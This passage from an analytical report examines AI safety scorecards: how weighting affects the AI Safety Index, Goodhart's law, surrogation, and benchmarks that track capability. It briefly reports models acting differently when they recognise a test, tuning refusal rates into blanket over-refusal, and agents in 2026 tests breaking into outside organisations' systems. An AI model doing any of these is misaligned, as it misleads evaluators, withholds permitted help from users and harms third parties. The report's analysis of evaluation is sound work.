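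An indicator's influence on the ranking doesn't always need to match its weight. If all companies fail a topic, that topic can't affect their order, but it still lowers their scores, as it should. Raising its weight until it did affect the order would only magnify trivial differences between failures. Negative correlations between indicators are more concerning, because an average then hides a conflict that readers may want to judge for themselves. Becker and colleagues cite an earlier review that recommended, for this reason, showing the Sustainable Society Index's indicators side by side instead of combining them into one score.

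### The AI Safety Index with other weights

The Future of Life Institute publishes a letter grade for each domain, which allows a rough test of whether its equal weights affect the result. The table below shows this report's own calculations, which convert each letter back to its number and combine the numbers in several ways. Two of the columns change the weight on current harms and split the remaining weight equally among the other domains.

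| Company | Published score | Letters, equal weights | Without current harms | Current harms at 40% | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.55 | 2.52 | 2.59 | 2.45 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2.10 | 2.12 | 2.07 | 2.05 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 1.95 | 1.94 | 1.96 | 1.87 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 1.05 | 1.12 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.97 | 0 |
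| xAI | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0 |

No choice of weights would change the first three places. Anthropic's letter grade is at least as good as OpenAI's in every domain, OpenAI's is at least as good as Google DeepMind's, and Google DeepMind's is at least as good as that of each company below it. A weighted average can't put a company behind one that it matches or beats in every domain. Meta, in fourth place, also does at least as well as xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral in every domain. In 31 of the 36 pairs of companies, no weighting can reverse the order.

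The other five pairs all involve current harms. Meta has a D- in that domain, while Z.ai and Alibaba both have a C-. Alibaba would overtake Meta if the weight on current harms rose from 17 to about 39 per cent. Leaving the domain out would move xAI from seventh place to fifth. Readers who care mostly about the harm chatbots do today would therefore rank the middle and bottom of the table differently from readers who care mostly about future catastrophes, but both would have the same three companies at the top.

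OpenAI and Anthropic both round to a C+ for risk assessment, but the institute says OpenAI leads that domain, so enough weight on it would put OpenAI first overall. If a C+ covers scores from 2.3 up to 2.7, OpenAI's lead there is less than 0.4. Given the published overall scores, OpenAI would then pass Anthropic only if risk assessment carried at least 57 per cent of the total weight, with the rest split equally, and few people would defend such a weighting.

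The gap between Z.ai and Alibaba is too narrow for the index to separate them. The institute places Z.ai ahead by 0.88 to 0.87. But Alibaba has the same letter grade in five domains and a better one in governance, so it leads by 0.68 to 0.57 when the scores are calculated from the letters. Both orders can be correct, because an F covers everything below 0.7 and Z.ai evidently has more points that the letters don't show.

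Using the geometric mean changes the result more than any of these weights. The top three stay in order, but the other six all score zero because each has an F for existential safety, so Meta and Mistral tie. Some readers may accept this because they think no amount of openness makes up for having no credible plan to control advanced AI. However, the exact zeros come from rounding scores to letter grades. With unrounded scores, a company with 0.5 for existential safety would keep some credit, and the six would probably have different scores.

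In the letter-based scores, existential safety has 17 per cent of the weight but accounts for only about 11 per cent of the variance, because six companies have the same grade. Governance accounts for about 20 per cent. The correlations between domains are all positive (0.60 to 0.97), which is why the companies' order depends so little on the weights. These figures are rough because there are only nine companies, but they fit the conditions that Dawes and Wainer described.

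The grades themselves could still be wrong. If the reviewers had given xAI a C- for current harms instead of an F, its letter-based score would have been 0.73 instead of 0.45, ahead of both Z.ai and Alibaba. For xAI, this one judgement about a set of incidents and test results matters more than most plausible changes in the weights.

### Why raters disagree

Company sustainability ratings have a much longer record than AI scorecards. Investors use them to judge companies' environmental, social and governance practices, usually abbreviated to ESG, and different agencies often rate the same company very differently. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, compared six leading agencies. They sorted the agencies' indicators into common categories and divided the disagreement into three sources:

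| Source of disagreement | Question | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | How does the agency measure each topic? | 56% |
| Scope | Which topics does it include? | 38% |
| Weight | How much does each topic count? | 6% |

Two raters of AI companies could differ in the same ways. They would differ in scope if only one included military use. They would differ in measurement if both included outside testing, but one counted the organisations that tested a model and the other assessed how much access those organisations had. A company that gave ten organisations one week's access to a finished product would do well with the first rater and badly with the second, even if both gave outside testing a fifth of the marks.

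The 6 per cent figure suggests that agreeing on weights would have removed little of the disagreement in that industry. But it reflects the weights that six agencies chose, and it need not hold for all ratings. A rater that put nearly all its weight on one topic would disagree with the others because of its weights.

Berg and colleagues also found a rater effect, in which an agency's overall view of a company influenced its measurements in particular categories. The institute's index could have the same problem because it relies on expert judgement. Its reviewers read evidence about named companies, and some graded several domains. If a reviewer who thinks well of Anthropic gives it the benefit of the doubt on both governance and testing, the grades in those domains will correlate more closely than the companies' practices do. The ranking will look robust to changes in weights partly because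 the grades in each domain reflect the same general opinion. There is no direct evidence that this happened, and good companies may simply be good at most things. Asking each reviewer to grade only one domain would help tell the two explanations apart.

Hospital ratings disagree for similar reasons. In 2015 Matthew Austin and colleagues compared four national ratings of American hospitals and found that they rarely agreed on which hospitals were best. The ratings had different aims and measured quality differently, so a hospital could do well on one and poorly on another without either rater making an error.

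Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose resolving disagreement between ESG ratings by making all raters use the same method. They argue that this would entrench an imperfect measure, make that measure easier for companies to manipulate and discourage work on better ones. They also found that the ratings contain useful information despite the disagreement, especially about the relationship between ESG scores and stock returns. Their case against a single method seems at least as strong for AI safety, where the methods are newer. It is weaker as an argument for tolerating disagreement, because investors can compare ESG scores with returns, while readers of conflicting AI safety scorecards have no similar record to consult.

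Berg (2025) does not expect ESG ratings to converge because, unlike credit ratings, they have no single measurable outcome. He favours standardising what companies disclose rather than how raters interpret it. For AI, that could mean requiring every company to report the same kinds of facts about outside testing and leaving each rater to judge how good the testing is.

### Arguing about weights or about indicators

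In the 1970s the police in Denver wanted to replace their standard bullet with one that would stop an attacker more reliably. Opponents said the proposed bullet caused far worse injuries. As Dawes tells it, both sides argued about particular bullets, which mixed up what a bullet should do with how each bullet behaved. Two researchers, Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman, separated the questions by asking policymakers which effects mattered and asking ballistics experts to rate the bullets on each. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so the researchers weighted the effects equally. They found a bullet that stopped attackers better than the existing one and was less likely to cause serious injury or endanger bystanders, and the city council accepted it.

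All but eight of the bullets were clearly inferior to some other bullet, and any weights would have selected one of those eight. The same check is worth doing first with a safety scorecard. If one company matches or beats another on every indicator, no choice of weights can reverse their order, so anyone who doubts it should question the choice of indicators or the accuracy of the grades. Changing the weights usually won't reverse the order either when the indicators correlate strongly and the gap between the companies is large.

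Raters should justify their weights when each company leads on something important. This is most likely when good results on one indicator tend to go with bad results on another. For example, releasing a model openly reduces the developer's control over it afterwards, so a rater who rewards both openness and control has to decide how much each matters. More data won't settle this, because informed people can agree on all the facts and still value the two differently. The rater should then show both scores and the weight at which the companies' order changes.

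Weights can also affect what companies do next, even where they can't change the current ranking. In the AI Safety Index, an improvement from C to C+ in any domain adds 0.05 to a company's overall score, whether it took a year of research on controlling advanced AI or a week of writing policy documents.

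## How does a measure come to replace the thing it measures?

A company that wants a better overall grade in the AI Safety Index therefore has a reason to write the policy documents first. If most companies do so, grades will rise faster than the companies' handling of risk improves, and readers will learn less from a C+ than they used to. The problem is much older than AI and has several causes that need different remedies.

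### Two laws from the 1970s

In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the amount of money in the economy, hoping to control inflation. Each bank tended to pick the measure of money that had followed national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures that the banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney that year Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, remarked that a regularity of this kind "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In a first-person account that seems to be his, which a blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he describes the remark as half a joke, based on limited evidence, and says he never expected people to use it seriously.

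The American psychologist Donald Campbell, who studied how to evaluate social programmes, noticed the problem independently, and Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, credits him with noticing it first. Campbell's law is that the more people rely on a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more likely it will be to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Campbell therefore expected the work itself to suffer, in addition to the loss of a useful statistic that Goodhart described.

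In an American school experiment in Texarkana, contractors gave extra lessons to children who had fallen behind, and were paid according to how much each child's test scores rose. An outside evaluator found that the contractors were teaching the answers to questions on the final test. The scores no longer showed what the children had learned, and the children had spent lessons memorising answers. The contractors replied that the agreed goal was a higher score on that test. An AI developer who trained a model on the questions in a safety test could make the same defence.

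In 1997 the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave Goodhart's law its best-known wording, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. Her version is more sweeping than Goodhart's, since he spoke only of a tendency.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Only the adversarial mechanism requires anyone to act against the interests of the person who relies on the measure.

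Regressional failure comes from noise. Suppose a funder scores many programmes, and each score is the programme's true quality plus an independent random error. Both follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. For a programme that scores 2:

expected true quality = score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error) = 2 × 1 / (1 + 1) = 1

Programmes with high scores tend to be good, but they also tend to have been lucky. If the funder scores the same programme again the next year and it has not changed, its expected score is 1, so the funder may wrongly conclude that it has declined.

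Manheim and Garrabrant regard this as unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of rational agents, treats it as the easiest type to overcome, because Bayesian statistics can correct for it. Both are right, because the correction removes the false expectation but not the noise. It leaves the ranking unchanged if every score is equally noisy, but can change it if some scores are more precise than others. Suppose a second programme scores 1.5 with an error variance of 0.25. Its expected quality is 1.5 / 1.25 = 1.2, so it is a better choice than the programme that scored 2. Similarly, a training scheme with placement figures for 200 alumni deserves more trust than one with slightly better figures for 20.

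El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the size of the damage depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal, or how often very large errors occur. With the normally distributed errors above, choosing a higher score always gives a better programme on average. Now suppose that scores are exact, except that one programme in a hundred gets ten extra points because of a data-entry error. A programme that scores 2 almost certainly deserves it, but one that scores 10 is almost certainly an average programme with a data error, so a funder who insists on the top score does worse than one who accepts a 2. The paper distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the measure further is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm.

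In extremal failure, people push the measure beyond the range in which anyone has checked it. Among AI models that refuse between 60 and 90 per cent of harmful requests, a higher refusal rate may well go with less misuse. A company could get close to 100 per cent by making its model refuse anything that mentions a chemical or a virus, but nurses and students would then move to models with weaker safeguards. Sometimes the measure itself stops working at the extreme, as in Manheim and Garrabrant's example of instruments that under-record wind speeds above their design limit. *Embedded Agency* points out that the change can be sudden, which makes this kind of failure harder to anticipate than noise.

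Causal failure occurs when someone changes the measure without changing what used to produce it. A funder may notice that research groups with a written safety plan have fewer accidents. If careful managers are the reason for both the plans and the lower accident rate, paying a consultant to write plans for the other groups won't reduce their accidents. Giving plans to half the groups, chosen at random, would reveal the mistake, but collecting more observations of the same kind would not.

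Adversarial failure involves someone whose aims differ from those of the people using the measure. A company that knows when an institute will test its model might supply a version with unusually tight safeguards. An incentive can also create those different aims. If a company pays outsiders for every flaw they report, some of them will split one flaw into five reports. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after the story (perhaps untrue) that British officials in India paid for dead cobras until people began to breed them. Audits and unannounced tests work better than statistical corrections, which are of little use because people can adapt to them too.

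The types often occur together. A company with a very high score may have been lucky, pushed an indicator too far or trained on the test, or more than one of these, and readers can't tell which from the score alone.

### Where the effort goes

An organisation can also neglect its real goal while reporting every figure honestly. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed jobs in which an employer can measure some tasks but not others. An employee's time and attention are limited, so time spent on one task usually makes it harder to do another. A bonus for the measured task therefore discourages work on the unmeasured one.

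For example, suppose the staff of a testing institute run evaluations and help companies repair the problems they find. The institute counts the evaluations but can't measure the repair work. Neither improves safety without the other, so let the safety value of a tester's work be the months spent on evaluations multiplied by the months spent on repairs. On a fixed salary, a tester willingly works ten months a year and divides them equally between the two, for a value of 5 × 5 = 25. With a bonus for every evaluation, the tester works eleven months and spends all of them on evaluations. The institute gets more work and a higher activity count, but the safety value falls to 11 × 0 = 0.

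Holmström and Milgrom showed that a fixed salary can be better than any bonus when only some tasks can be measured, even if the employer could easily reward those tasks. Their conclusion assumes that staff are willing to do some work without a bonus and that the tasks compete for their time. If running evaluations made repairs easier, a bonus for evaluations could help with both. Where tasks do compete, Holmström and Milgrom suggested dividing them between jobs, so that an employer can reward measurable work without drawing other staff away from the rest.

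A composite index can cover more tasks than a single count, but it creates a choice between cheap and expensive points. Suppose an index gives a third of the marks each to publishing safety documents, fixing the flaws that testers find and training staff. Full marks for documents take 2 staff-months and full marks for fixing take 20, and partial work earns marks in proportion. With four staff-months to spend, a company could gain:

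documents first, then fixing: 1/3 × 2/2 + 1/3 × 2/20 = 0.37

fixing only: 1/3 × 4/20 = 0.07

A month spent on documents raises the score ten times as much as a month spent on fixing, although both topics have the same weight. To make the gains equal, the designer would have to give fixing ten times the weight of documents. The weights would then depend on how much work each topic takes, which differs between companies, and not on how important the topic is.

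Multiplying the scores instead of adding them helps only by stopping a company from writing documents and fixing nothing, because its total would then be zero. As long as the company already has some marks for training, its best use of the four months is still two on documents and two on fixing.

If complete documents prevented as much harm as fixing every flaw, a company would be right to write them first, because they take less work. The incentive to earn the easiest points is bad only when those points are out of proportion to the harm avoided, as EleutherAI feared they would be in the transparency index. Safety benchmarks can have a similar fault, because a developer may be able to raise its score simply by making the model more capable.

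### Forgetting what the measure was for

People can also come to treat a measure as the goal without meaning to exploit it, which accounting researchers call surrogation. For example, a company might use a survey score to track customer satisfaction. A manager who surrogates stops thinking of the score as an imperfect sign of satisfaction and makes decisions as if the two were the same. Someone who games a measure, by contrast, knows that it is not the goal.

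*Lost in Translation* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2012) reports two experiments on how pay affects surrogation. Surrogation was less common among managers whose pay depended on several measures of a strategic goal than among those whose pay depended on only one, though the result doesn't imply that using several measures removes it. A likely reason for the difference is that people can easily substitute one number for a vague goal, but when they have several numbers that don't quite agree, they can see that each is only partial.

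In *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (2013), the three researchers later found that managers who helped select the strategy surrogated less. Discussing the strategy without a say in the choice did not have the same benefit. For a safety programme, this suggests that a meeting to explain next year's targets is a weak defence against surrogation, and that staff should help decide what the programme is for.

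*The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation* (Akinyele, 2019) also found that performance pay increased surrogation. Eighty online workers, standing in for managers, each read a short business case and made decisions about it, with either fixed or performance-related pay, in a company whose culture stressed either control or flexibility. The culture made no significant difference, but with about 20 people in each of the four conditions, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

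Removing the bonus may not prevent surrogation. A later study, *Surrogation*, found that managers treat a measure as the goal when it is merely present, even if their pay doesn't depend on it, and offered evidence that this takes less mental effort than keeping the goal in mind. This is relevant to AI safety, where few people receive a bonus for an index score. For example, the directors of a training scheme may report the share of alumni with jobs in the field so often that they begin to prefer applicants who would have found such jobs anyway. But these experiments used simplified decisions in a short session, so it is less certain how strongly people surrogate over years in a real organisation, where they can see the consequences.

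### Hospital waiting times

England's health service between 2001 and 2005 provides unusually good evidence about targets, because the stakes were high and outsiders investigated the figures. Each year the government gave every hospital trust zero to three stars, based largely on whether it met a few key targets. The ratings were public, and the chief executive of a trust with no stars could be dismissed. Ambulance services soon received stars as well. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood examined the results in *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006).

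The reported improvements were large. In 2002, 23 per cent of patients in accident and emergency departments spent more than four hours there. By the spring of 2004 the figure had fallen to 5.3 per cent, although more people were using the departments. A target dating from 1996 required ambulances to reach 75 per cent of potentially life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Many services made little progress until the target counted towards their star ratings, when their reported performance rose sharply.

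There was also a good deal of gaming. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside, because the four-hour limit ran only from when they came through the door. Some brought in extra staff for the week in which the government measured waiting times. Inspectors found that about a third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. One service's response times clustered suspiciously just under eight minutes, with very few just over. Services also disagreed about what was life-threatening. Some put under 10 per cent of calls in this category and others over 50 per cent, so they were not working towards the same target.

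The most serious case followed the pattern Holmström and Milgrom had described. The eye hospital in Bristol met its target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost some of their sight over two years as a result.

*Explaining Goodhart's Law*, a blog post from the Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank, uses the patients waiting in ambulances to argue that a proxy used as a target will either lose its connection to the goal or invite gaming. The wider evidence doesn't support such a strong conclusion. Carol Propper and colleagues compared England with Scotland, which had no such regime, and found in 2010 that the targets had shortened long waits for planned treatment. They found no sign that hospitals had neglected less closely monitored care overall, or that patients left hospital in worse health. This suggests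 that what happened in Bristol was not typical, though it doesn't excuse it.

Bevan and Hood could not say how much of the reported improvement was real, since nobody had audited the figures systematically. They recommended regular audits and less predictable measurement, so that managers could not prepare for a known week or a known threshold. Both would be sensible for AI too. If a company knows that a score of 80 leads to a release and 79 to a delay, a cluster of results at 80 and 81 should make an auditor suspicious.

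### When the scorekeeper changes the score

In England the people being measured did most of the gaming, but the World Bank's *Doing Business* index failed partly because of the people who compiled it. From 2003 the Bank rated countries on how easily a local company could operate, and by the end it covered 190 countries. It asked lawyers, accountants and officials about the rules that would apply to a standard imaginary company, usually in the country's largest business city. The overall score was a simple average of the scores on ten topics, such as starting a business, getting electricity and paying taxes.

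Governments took the ranking seriously. In 2012 Vladimir Putin ordered his government to raise Russia from 120th place to 20th by 2018, and Russia ranked 28th in the last edition. The index probably encouraged some useful reforms, but a government could improve its rank by concentrating on the listed procedures in the listed city. In 2015 Mary Hallward-Driemeier and Lant Pritchett compared the index with surveys in which companies reported how long procedures had really taken, and found little relationship between the two, because what happened to a company often depended on the deal it could reach with officials. The official rules could therefore improve a great deal without most businesses noticing.

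In August 2020 the World Bank suspended its Doing Business index because of irregularities in the 2018 and 2020 data. A review found that they affected China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan. The Bank ended the index in September 2021, when it published an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale. The firm concluded that staff had altered China's data under pressure from senior managers, raising its rank in the 2018 edition from 85th to 78th. When the data were altered, the Bank was seeking more capital from its member governments, including China's. Kristalina Georgieva, who had been the Bank's chief executive and now led the International Monetary Fund, rejected the findings about her, and the fund's board kept her in the job.

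Goodhart had noticed a similar problem in monetary policy, where authorities that set a target want to show that it has worked, so they may change their own behaviour or overlook manipulation by others. The World Bank had an additional motive because it depended on governments whose laws it was grading. Publishing a formula with equal weights did not prevent manipulation, because staff could change the data instead. A country in the crowded middle of a ranking needs only a small change in its score to gain several places.

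### Measuring something that adapts

People and institutions usually need time to adapt to a measure. Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026), in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, argue that AI removes this delay. A school has to work out what an exam rewards and change its lessons, but an AI developer can use a test to train a model, and the training will reinforce whatever raises the score, whether or not anyone intended it. Models can also recognise when they are being tested. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software that detected an emissions test and changed how the car ran, whereas an AI model might learn to behave differently in tests without anyone telling it to.

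Gasser and colleagues conclude that measurement is useful but inherently unstable, and that every metric decays if developers optimise for it hard enough. They point out that OpenAI found several standard tests mixed into GPT-4's training data, and that Meta reported similar contamination for Llama 2. A higher score can then mean either that the model is better or that it has already seen the questions.

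Running a test doesn't normally change a model, so the claim that models absorb the lessons of an evaluation while it is going on overstates the speed of the process. The developer changes the model later, through training, and only if the questions or results reach the training process. Testers can therefore keep a test accurate for longer by keeping its questions secret, and they can estimate how much accuracy it has lost by comparing scores on public and new questions. If a model gets 90 per cent on public questions and 70 per cent on new, equally difficult ones, familiarity may account for much of the 20-point gap. Secrecy helps less if a model can tell that it is being tested even when the questions are new.

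Not every widely used measure decays as badly. The American cost-of-living index seemed relatively resistant to distortion in Campbell's day, despite its use in political decisions. English waiting times really did fall while hospitals were under great pressure to report that they had. The speed of decay matters because a test that works for three years can still inform many decisions.

Of the remedies Gasser and colleagues propose, using several measures has the most support. They object to unified scores because safety, fairness and robustness can move in different directions, and a single number conceals this. The experiments on surrogation also favour several measures over one. But the number of measures matters less than whether gaming one lowers the score on another. A company that makes its model refuse almost everything will do well on a test of harmful requests and badly on a test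 of harmless ones, so those two measures constrain each other. Counts of documents and repairs don't, since a company can publish a great deal without making its repair record any worse. Adding indicators is therefore not enough to stop a company from pursuing whichever points are easiest to earn.

Another proposal is to check continually whether a measure still tracks what it should. The proposed warning signs include sudden saturation, shrinking differences between the best systems, contaminated training data, and test gains that don't appear in real use. Saturation and shrinking differences are ambiguous, because they would also occur if every developer had made its models safe. Comparing test results with real outcomes is more informative, but it needs data on those outcomes. Gasser and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which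 found that monitoring of AI systems after release is much less developed than testing before it. Better monitoring would make the comparison possible for common harms such as fraud, though not for rare catastrophes.

They would also give every major evaluation framework an expiry date, so that it lapses unless someone shows that it still works. This would remove outdated tests but make comparisons over time harder, as happened when the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index changed its indicators. Running the old and new versions side by side for one edition would preserve most of the comparison, but the extra work would need funding.

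Their idea of "reflexive oversight" is less developed. Regulators would rely less on fixed numbers and more on regular reviews in which engineers, independent researchers and affected people ask who is being harmed and what would count as failure. Reviewers can notice things that no indicator covers. Their example is the US Food and Drug Administration's approach to medical devices that use AI, in which the applicant sets out in advance how the product will change and how it will validate each change. This is a sensible way to control changes to a device, but it doesn't require the regulator to revise its own methods. Reviews can also become a formality, and a programme could easily report the number of reviews held as an activity count.

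Finally, they want a body whose main job is to evaluate the evaluations. The record of outside scrutiny is encouraging, although one could ask who would evaluate that body. An outside evaluator exposed the teaching to the test in Texarkana, inspectors found the altered ambulance times, and an outside law firm established what had happened to China's data. In each case the outsiders had enough access to see more than the published figures.

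### Whom do outside evaluations serve?

Organisations that test AI companies' models often lack that kind of security, because the companies decide whether to give them access. Some campaigners who want governments to ban superintelligence argue that this dependence has made evaluation bodies harmful. Their criticism covers METR and Apollo Research, two non-profit or formerly non-profit testing groups, and the UK AI Security Institute.

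The campaigners argue that evaluations protect people only if someone must act on a bad result, and they knew of no model that a company had been forced to hold back because of an outside test. They also think that evaluations reverse the burden of proof. Since many experts have warned of extinction, they believe companies should have to show that their research is safe, but companies may now continue until an outsider shows that a particular model is dangerous. Their third objection is that the companies control when testers get access and what they may publish, and that many testers used to work for the companies. Evaluators who fear losing access may keep quiet, while the company can advertise that independent experts have examined its model, so in the campaigners' view public money and donations pay for the companies' public relations.

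Defenders reply that AI laws exist, including in the European Union, South Korea, California and New York, and that evaluators' work helped bring some of them about. They also argue that it is hard to pass a law requiring safety tests before anyone knows how to run them, so building the tests and organisations now makes later regulation easier. On staff, they say that expertise is scarce and that people also move between banks and financial regulators. They would judge an evaluator by its decisions rather than its employees' past jobs or friendships.

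Evaluations can be useful without legal force. OpenAI repaired flaws that British and American government testers reported, without a law compelling it to. The defenders' list of laws is only a partial answer, because a law on AI doesn't necessarily oblige a company to delay a model when outsiders find a danger. On the burden of proof, the two sides disagree mainly about politics. Many defenders would like companies to have to prove safety, but doubt that legislators will demand it soon.

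The concern that evaluators depend on the companies they test is the hardest to dismiss, particularly after *Doing Business*. Even an evaluator that falsifies nothing can be useful for public relations if readers treat "tested by independent experts" as if it meant "safe", which is surrogation by the audience. The UK institute has said that its tests are not safety certificates, but a company can mention the test and leave out the caveat. A legal right of access would reduce the dependence, as would a rule allowing evaluators to publish unfavourable results without the company's consent. Some supporters of evaluations also want testers to decide beforehand what should happen after a bad result, which would make it much easier to see whether a company had ignored one.

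## Do better scores go with safer outcomes?

A measure that people game or advertise can still be informative, as English waiting times were. To find out whether a safety score is informative, someone has to check whether organisations with high scores go on to cause less harm than those with low scores.

For AI companies this comparison is difficult, partly because the number of known incidents also depends on use (exposure) and reporting. Suppose two companies run AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision:

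| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent runs in a year | 1,000,000 | 50,000 |
| Incidents per million runs | 5 | 40 |
| Actual incidents | 5 | 2 |
| Share found and disclosed | 80% | 25% |
| Expected number disclosed | 4 | 0.5 |

A's agents are eight times safer per run, but A discloses eight times as many incidents. A good scorecard would probably rank A first, while a newspaper that counted incidents would rank it last. A also causes more incidents in total, so the public has reason to worry about it even if its practices are better.

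The small number of companies is another obstacle. In the AI Safety Index, current harms is the domain closest to an outcome, and the Future of Life Institute describes it as covering demonstrated results rather than promises. Converting the published letter grades to numbers gives a correlation of 0.74 between a company's grade for current harms and its average grade in the other five domains. But with nine companies, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.15 to 0.94, or from very weak to nearly perfect. A study would need about 85 companies to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3.

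The 0.74 is also weak evidence because members of the same panel graded all the domains, and because the grade for current harms rests partly on safety benchmarks. These are standard sets of test questions or tasks, and a model can score well on them and still cause harm.

### Safety tests that track capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues found in *Safetywashing* (2024) that many safety benchmarks measure something close to general ability. To test whether a model could do well on these benchmarks simply by being more capable, they took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning and put each test on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the single weighted combination of the 12 scores on which the models differed most. This combination captured about 71 per cent of the variation between models, and they used it as each model's capability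 score. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed.

The table gives some of the results. Ren and colleagues arranged every benchmark so that a higher score means a safer model. A negative correlation therefore means that more capable models did worse.

| Benchmark | What a high score indicates | Correlation with capability |
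|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts (used in research on supervising AI) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving the kind of answers people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating people alike whatever their age, gender or race | 0.33 |
| GCG | Resisting automatically generated attacks on safeguards | -0.28 |
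| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text-based games | -0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | -0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge that could help make biological weapons | -0.88 |

The capability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another. By that standard, QuALITY, ETHICS, TruthfulQA and MT-Bench are hard to tell apart from capability tests. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined had this problem. They used the term "safetywashing" for presenting capability gains as progress in safety. For example, a company can train a larger model and report the rise in its TruthfulQA score as safety work.

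Ren and colleagues cite the example of Google DeepMind, which reported results on part of a bias benchmark called BBQ as a safety metric. The questions in that part contain enough information to settle the answer, and the benchmark's makers included them only as a contrast with the ambiguous questions that test for bias. Scores on that part had a correlation of 0.77 with capability, compared with -0.37 for the ambiguous questions. Ren and colleagues also suspect that some researchers describe capability work as safety work to win grants, which gives funders a reason to read such claims carefully.

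The choice of formula can matter as much as the subject of the test. Calibration is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose one model gets 60 per cent of answers right and always says it is 60 per cent confident, while another gets 90 per cent right and always says 90. Both are perfectly calibrated. A common measure called the Brier score, for which lower is better, adds a term for accuracy to the calibration error:

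first model: 0 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24

second model: 0 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09

The second model appears much better calibrated, but the only difference is that it knows more. Across the chat models, accuracy had a correlation of 0.96 with performance on the Brier score and 0.20 with a measure of calibration error alone.

Ren and colleagues set the cutoff for a low correlation at 0.40, which is more precise than their data allow. With 26 models, a measured correlation of 0.33 is compatible with a true value from about -0.06 to 0.64. Several of the models also came from the same families, such as Llama, so they weren't 26 independent cases. The very high and very low values in the table are much more reliable than those in the middle.

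A benchmark that correlates highly with capability can still be useful. If capable models repeat fewer misconceptions, their users are better informed. But the correlation undermines the claim that the developer's safety programme caused the improvement. Overall risk may not have fallen either, since the same growth in capability gives a model more knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. Ren and colleagues compared benchmarks with capability and training compute, but not with harm, so a low correlation with either doesn't show that a benchmark predicts safer outcomes.

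The exact figures are now mainly of historical interest, because developers have since released models far stronger than Mixtral 8x22B and Llama-3 70B, which had the highest capability scores among the paper's listed examples. The correlations can also change between generations of models. Ren and colleagues thought that ANLI, a benchmark of deliberately difficult language questions, may have measured something distinct in earlier models before it came to track capability. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) describes the study as the closest precedent for its own method, but it looks at a different problem and does not recalculate the correlations. It finds that the typical academic paper tests models well behind the best available at the time, which is another reason to be careful with old benchmark results.

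The Future of Life Institute still uses four benchmarks in its index: two from Stanford, TrustLLM, and a set from the Center for AI Safety, where several of the *Safetywashing* researchers worked. The center's set covers resistance to misuse, honesty under pressure and ethical restraint, among other things. These are mostly tendencies rather than knowledge, and the tendencies that Ren and colleagues tested did not rise with capability. However, they did not test the four benchmarks as a whole, so how much the benchmarks reflect capability is uncertain.

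The index's reviewers were sceptical of benchmarks too. One described passing them as "basic functionality", and several pointed out that companies with strong results had also been linked to serious harm. They cited lawsuits involving OpenAI and Google DeepMind, alleging that chatbots had contributed to deaths and self-harm, and a $375 million jury finding against Meta over children's safety. These companies have huge numbers of users, so comparing lawsuits has the same problem as comparing companies A and B.

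### The index and the incidents of 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI hold the top two places in the July 2026 index. The index covers evidence up to 3 June, so later events offer a rough test of it. OpenAI and the testing group METR reported in August that agents OpenAI was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. At the end of July, according to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured security tests.

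This does not prove that the index ranks companies in reverse order of safety. The worst pattern for the index would be incidents at all four of the leading companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) and at none of the other five. If incidents struck four of the nine companies at random, the chance of that pattern would be 1 in 126. But even that pattern could have a cause other than poor safety practices.

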